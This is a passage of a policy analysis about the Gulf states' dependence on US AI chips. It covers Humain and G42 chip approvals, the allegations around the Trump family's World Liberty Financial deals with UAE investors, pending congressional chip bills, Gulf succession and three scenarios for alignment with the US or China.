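Gulf companies' need for future chips ties them more tightly to the US. Humain wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The 2030 target would take 950,000 chips at Soliman's rate of 500,000 per gigawatt, or 665,000 at Leber and colleagues' estimate of 35,000 per 100-megawatt data centre. Humain has approval for 35,000, about 4 or 5% of what it needs for 2030, so it has to stay on good terms with BIS for years.

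Gulf companies seldom publish how long their contracts last. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, told investors in 2025 that its contracts typically lasted two to five years. Microsoft's plan to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE runs from 2023 to the end of 2029. If Gulf contracts last about as long, many will come up for renewal around the time the first chips need replacing, and a new government in Washington, Riyadh or Abu Dhabi could then change direction at relatively low cost.

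Outside investors may be a longer-lasting tie. Humain aims to list its shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029, partly because the Public Investment Fund (PIF) wants its companies to rely less on state money. Hancock cites an estimate by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt. The estimate assumes that companies build about half of the data centre capacity they have announced. Shareholders in New York and banks that are owed money would object to a quarrel that stopped chip deliveries. Soliman told Hancock that Humain was seeking outside money partly to prepare for an arrangement with Washington like G42's.

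Trained staff tie the UAE to US technology less strongly than they tie Saudi Arabia. Leber and colleagues cite a report that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia. Foreign engineers can leave, and the war has given them a reason to. Those who stay can learn to use other chips, as the AraLLaMA team did with Huawei's.

### The World Liberty Financial dispute

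A private investment also makes the UAE's position in Washington vulnerable. Donald Trump and his sons launched World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in September 2024. Their co-founders were Steve Witkoff, who became Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and Witkoff's sons.

According to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, Sheikh Tahnoon signed a deal to buy 49% of World Liberty four days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The buyer, a weeks-old company called Aryam Investment 1, paid $500 million. Trump family companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his job at G42.

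The second deal used USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to always be worth one dollar. The issuer takes a customer's dollars, invests them in safe assets such as government debt and keeps the interest. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 for its $2 billion investment in Binance. As long as Binance held the coins, World Liberty could earn interest on the money behind them. At 4%, the interest would be $80 million a year, of which the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Senate Democrats quote.

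The Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the first deal. The right-hand column gives other possible explanations, which did not come from the Democrats.

| Date | Action | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | A Treasury-led committee clears G42's investment in the chip company Cerebras | Cerebras, an American company, needed clearance to go public |
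| 8 May 2025 | The Treasury announces faster reviews for some foreign investors | The programme is not only for Emiratis |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule | The rule limited about 150 countries, and US companies opposed it |
| 13 May 2025 | The State Department approves $1.4 billion of arms for the UAE | The UAE was already a major buyer |
| 14 May 2025 | Preliminary agreement on 500,000 chips a year | American companies would receive 80% |
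| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission drops its case against Binance | It also dropped cases against other crypto companies |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao | Trump favoured the crypto industry in general |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department approves 35,000 chips for G42 | Humain got the same number that day |
| 22 January 2026 | MGX gains 15% of TikTok's US business | Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake took equal stakes |
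| 23 February 2026 | G42 announces its chip-security framework within a State Department programme | This was G42's announcement, not a US concession |

The order of events is consistent with Sheikh Tahnoon buying favours. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that he invested in people who were about to take power and who already wanted Gulf money and looser rules. The Senate Democrats write only that the decisions "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme.

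Saudi Arabia's Humain has no known stake in World Liberty, yet it got the same chip allowance as G42, which suggests that the UAE did not need the investment to win that approval. The comparison is imperfect because Saudi Arabia's PIF had put $2 billion into the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. The July 2026 rule, which came after the Democrats' report, is more suspicious because only the UAE gained, though the UAE's help in the war could also explain that. CNBC's article *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* notes that the rule itself contains no evidence that the World Liberty deals influenced it.

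Proving an exchange would require evidence that someone linked the money to a decision, and no such evidence is public. It could be a message between the parties, testimony from an official, or records of political appointees overruling BIS staff after a call from the family.

The White House and World Liberty deny any conflict of interest (International Business Times UK, *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions*, 2026). In November 2026 Trump confirmed that he co-owned the company but said he knew nothing about its investors from the UAE (International Business Times UK, *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'*, 2026). Eric Trump had signed the deal. The Emirati government is not known to have replied publicly to the allegation. When the UAE's ambassador welcomed the July rule, he credited decades of cooperation across six US presidencies (*Statement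 by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*, 2026).

The legal position is also uncertain. The Constitution forbids a sitting president to accept payments from foreign governments without Congress's consent, and House Oversight Democrats' *Professionalized Corruption* (2026) accuses Trump of breaking that ban through his crypto businesses. But the parties signed the Aryam deal before he took office, and the buyer was formally a company, not a state.

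### What Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, about three months before G42's deadline. They have at least 258 of 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported an early count of 53 of 100 Senate seats for Democrats, including two independents.

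Those majorities can pass a bill to reverse the UAE's upgrade if it gets past a Senate filibuster, but Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats would need up to 32 House Republicans and, on the early count, 14 Republican senators.

Democrats do not need Trump's consent to investigate. Elizabeth Warren will chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. She called the July rule "corrupt" and demanded that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, testify about it. According to Raw Story's *'What in the world?' Trump sons face big trouble* (2026), she said "that's what subpoenas were invented for" when asked whether she would compel Trump's sons to appear if they refused. World Liberty's own token had just lost more than 60% of its value in a day. On 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026)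 told Eric Trump to preserve his records on the company. They could not enforce that demand while in the minority, but they can issue subpoenas from January.

Hearings could affect G42 even if they prove no wrongdoing. An American company thinking of buying a majority stake would have to consider whether Congress would ask for its emails with Sheikh Tahnoon. BIS officials might also hesitate to renew the approval while Warren's committee was asking why they had granted it.

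Several chip bills were pending in early December, and both parties support them. Republican and Democratic leaders had agreed to put the first three in the table into the annual defence bill, according to Faisal.

| Bill | What it would mean for the Gulf | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips, including those in the UAE | Due to join the defence bill |
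| AI OVERWATCH Act | Limits on Chinese use of chips in overseas data centres; an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales to China | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | No direct limits, but less chipmaking equipment for China would make Huawei a weaker alternative | Due to join the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | BIS could control remote access directly | Passed the House in January 2026 |
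| Cloud Security Act | Cloud companies could report suspected misuse | Introduced in June 2026 |

Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January lapses and must be reintroduced. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also give Congress 30 days to block certain other chip licences. The Act is directed at China and other countries of concern, so Congress probably could not use this power to block Humain's licences.

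The parties differ more about the UAE than about China. Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren supports it, along with the Chip Security and MATCH Acts. Republicans also led the early investigations of G42, and in May 2025 John Moolenaar said that Gulf chip deals needed verifiable guardrails. But few Republicans have joined Democrats in attacking the Trump family's Emirati investor. A future Republican president might therefore keep the UAE's status and add inspections, while a Democrat might first review how the UAE obtained it.

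A Democratic president would probably not end the relationship. The Biden administration designated the UAE a Major Defense Partner, and during Biden's term G42 gave up Huawei's hardware and won investment from Microsoft. American technology ties with the Gulf have already survived one change of party in the White House, though their terms changed a great deal.

### Succession in the Gulf

There has been no comparable test on the Gulf side. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is 41, has dominated Saudi policy since 2017. He is prime minister and chairs the PIF, which owns Humain. Technology policy need not change when he succeeds his father, King Salman, who is 90, and he could then rule for decades.

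The larger uncertainty is what would happen if the crown prince died early or was ousted in a palace coup. He has no publicly named heir. Saudi Arabia's basic law, as amended in 2017, bars the king and crown prince from coming from the same branch of the family once the throne has passed beyond the founder's sons. The next heir might therefore be a cousin with his own allies and less attachment to Humain.

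In the UAE, President Mohamed bin Zayed is 65. The rulers of the seven emirates elect the president to five-year terms, and his re-election in May 2027 is widely expected to be a formality. His son Khaled, 44, has been crown prince of Abu Dhabi since 2023 and joined Trump at a business forum there in May 2025. An orderly succession would probably preserve the UAE's alignment with US technology.

Sheikh Tahnoon matters more to the technology relationship than his title suggests. He oversees national security, G42 and MGX, so American officials who want action on chips can go to one person. If he left, Abu Dhabi would need Nvidia just as much, but the man who made many of the promises would be gone. A successor could honour G42's written commitments but feel less bound by private ones.

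Personal rule also makes sudden reversals possible. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar in June 2017 and restored them in January 2021, without an election or a change of ruler in any of the four. But a government that broke with Washington over chips would have to wait years for comparable computing power, while neighbours can resume flights and trade within weeks.

### Public opinion

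Surveys give little sign that citizens would resist a turn towards China. The 2023 Arab Youth Survey, by the public relations firm ASDA'A BCW, interviewed 3,600 people aged 18 to 24 in 18 Arab countries. About 80% called China an ally of their country, against 72% for the United States. These figures are not specific to the Gulf, and they predate the wars in Gaza and Iran. Arab Barometer, a research network, found that favourable views of the United States in Tunisia fell from 40% to 10% in October 2023. Tunisia may be a poor guide to Gulf opinion, however, because it hosts no large American base and gets no American protection from Iran.

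These surveys did not cover whose chips a ministry should buy, and people in Gulf monarchies may answer political questions cautiously. Public opinion could still limit how openly rulers align with Washington, especially now that Iranian missiles have hit American-owned sites in their countries. There is more evidence of public doubt about the spending itself. Leber and colleagues report that listeners mocked Humain executives online for giving so few details of their plans on a popular Saudi podcast in May 2026.

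### Three paths

The first public test is G42's deadline in April 2027.

| Path | What would happen by April 2027 | Later signs |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper US alignment | American investors take a majority of G42, and BIS gives it open-ended approval | Saudi Arabia gets similar terms; governments move from Chinese to American clouds |
| Stable division by layer | BIS grants a short extension, or G42 goes back to ordinary licences | Huawei stays in phone networks, and Chinese models run on Nvidia chips |
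| Return towards China | The approval lapses, and BIS delays or refuses new licences | A Gulf government installs tens of thousands of Huawei chips |

Deeper alignment would require Gulf governments to give up Chinese products that work. Lawfare suggests that Washington ask them to replace Chinese cloud services. It reports that in 2025 the UAE's TAMM platform for public services relied on Tencent Cloud, and that Huawei Cloud was helping the Saudi government build a data platform in Riyadh. Moving either platform to an American provider would be better evidence of alignment than another large chip order, because Gulf governments want the chips anyway.

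Division by layer is the most likely path until at least 2029. It suits Gulf buyers and needs no new law or treaty, and Washington has so far tolerated it. It could also expand to include other countries. MGX has increased its investment in a Paris data centre with the French AI company Mistral, and Aramco is a partner of Pasqal, a French quantum computing firm. Leber and colleagues see both as attempts to keep options outside the American and Chinese systems. Such projects do not yet offer a substitute for Nvidia.

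This path depends on Washington continuing to treat chips separately from other issues. If Congress or a new president made access to American processors conditional on Gulf states removing Huawei equipment from their phone networks, Gulf governments would have to choose between the two, which they have avoided doing since the F-35 talks. They would probably bargain for time, because replacing the equipment would take years and the next chip delivery might be only months away.

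A return towards China would need both a long American refusal and a Chinese supplier with chips to spare. In 16-bit arithmetic, a GB300 does about 2,500 trillion operations a second and Huawei's Ascend 910C about 780 trillion. Matching the 35,000 chips approved for G42 would therefore take:

35,000 × 2,500 ÷ 780 ≈ 112,000 Ascends

Newer Huawei chips would reduce that number, but a cluster of them would also need different software. In 2025 Huawei was offering Gulf customers a few thousand of its older chips. An order for 50,000 chips, with Huawei engineers moving to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh to install them, would be the clearest sign that a Gulf government had stopped waiting for Washington.
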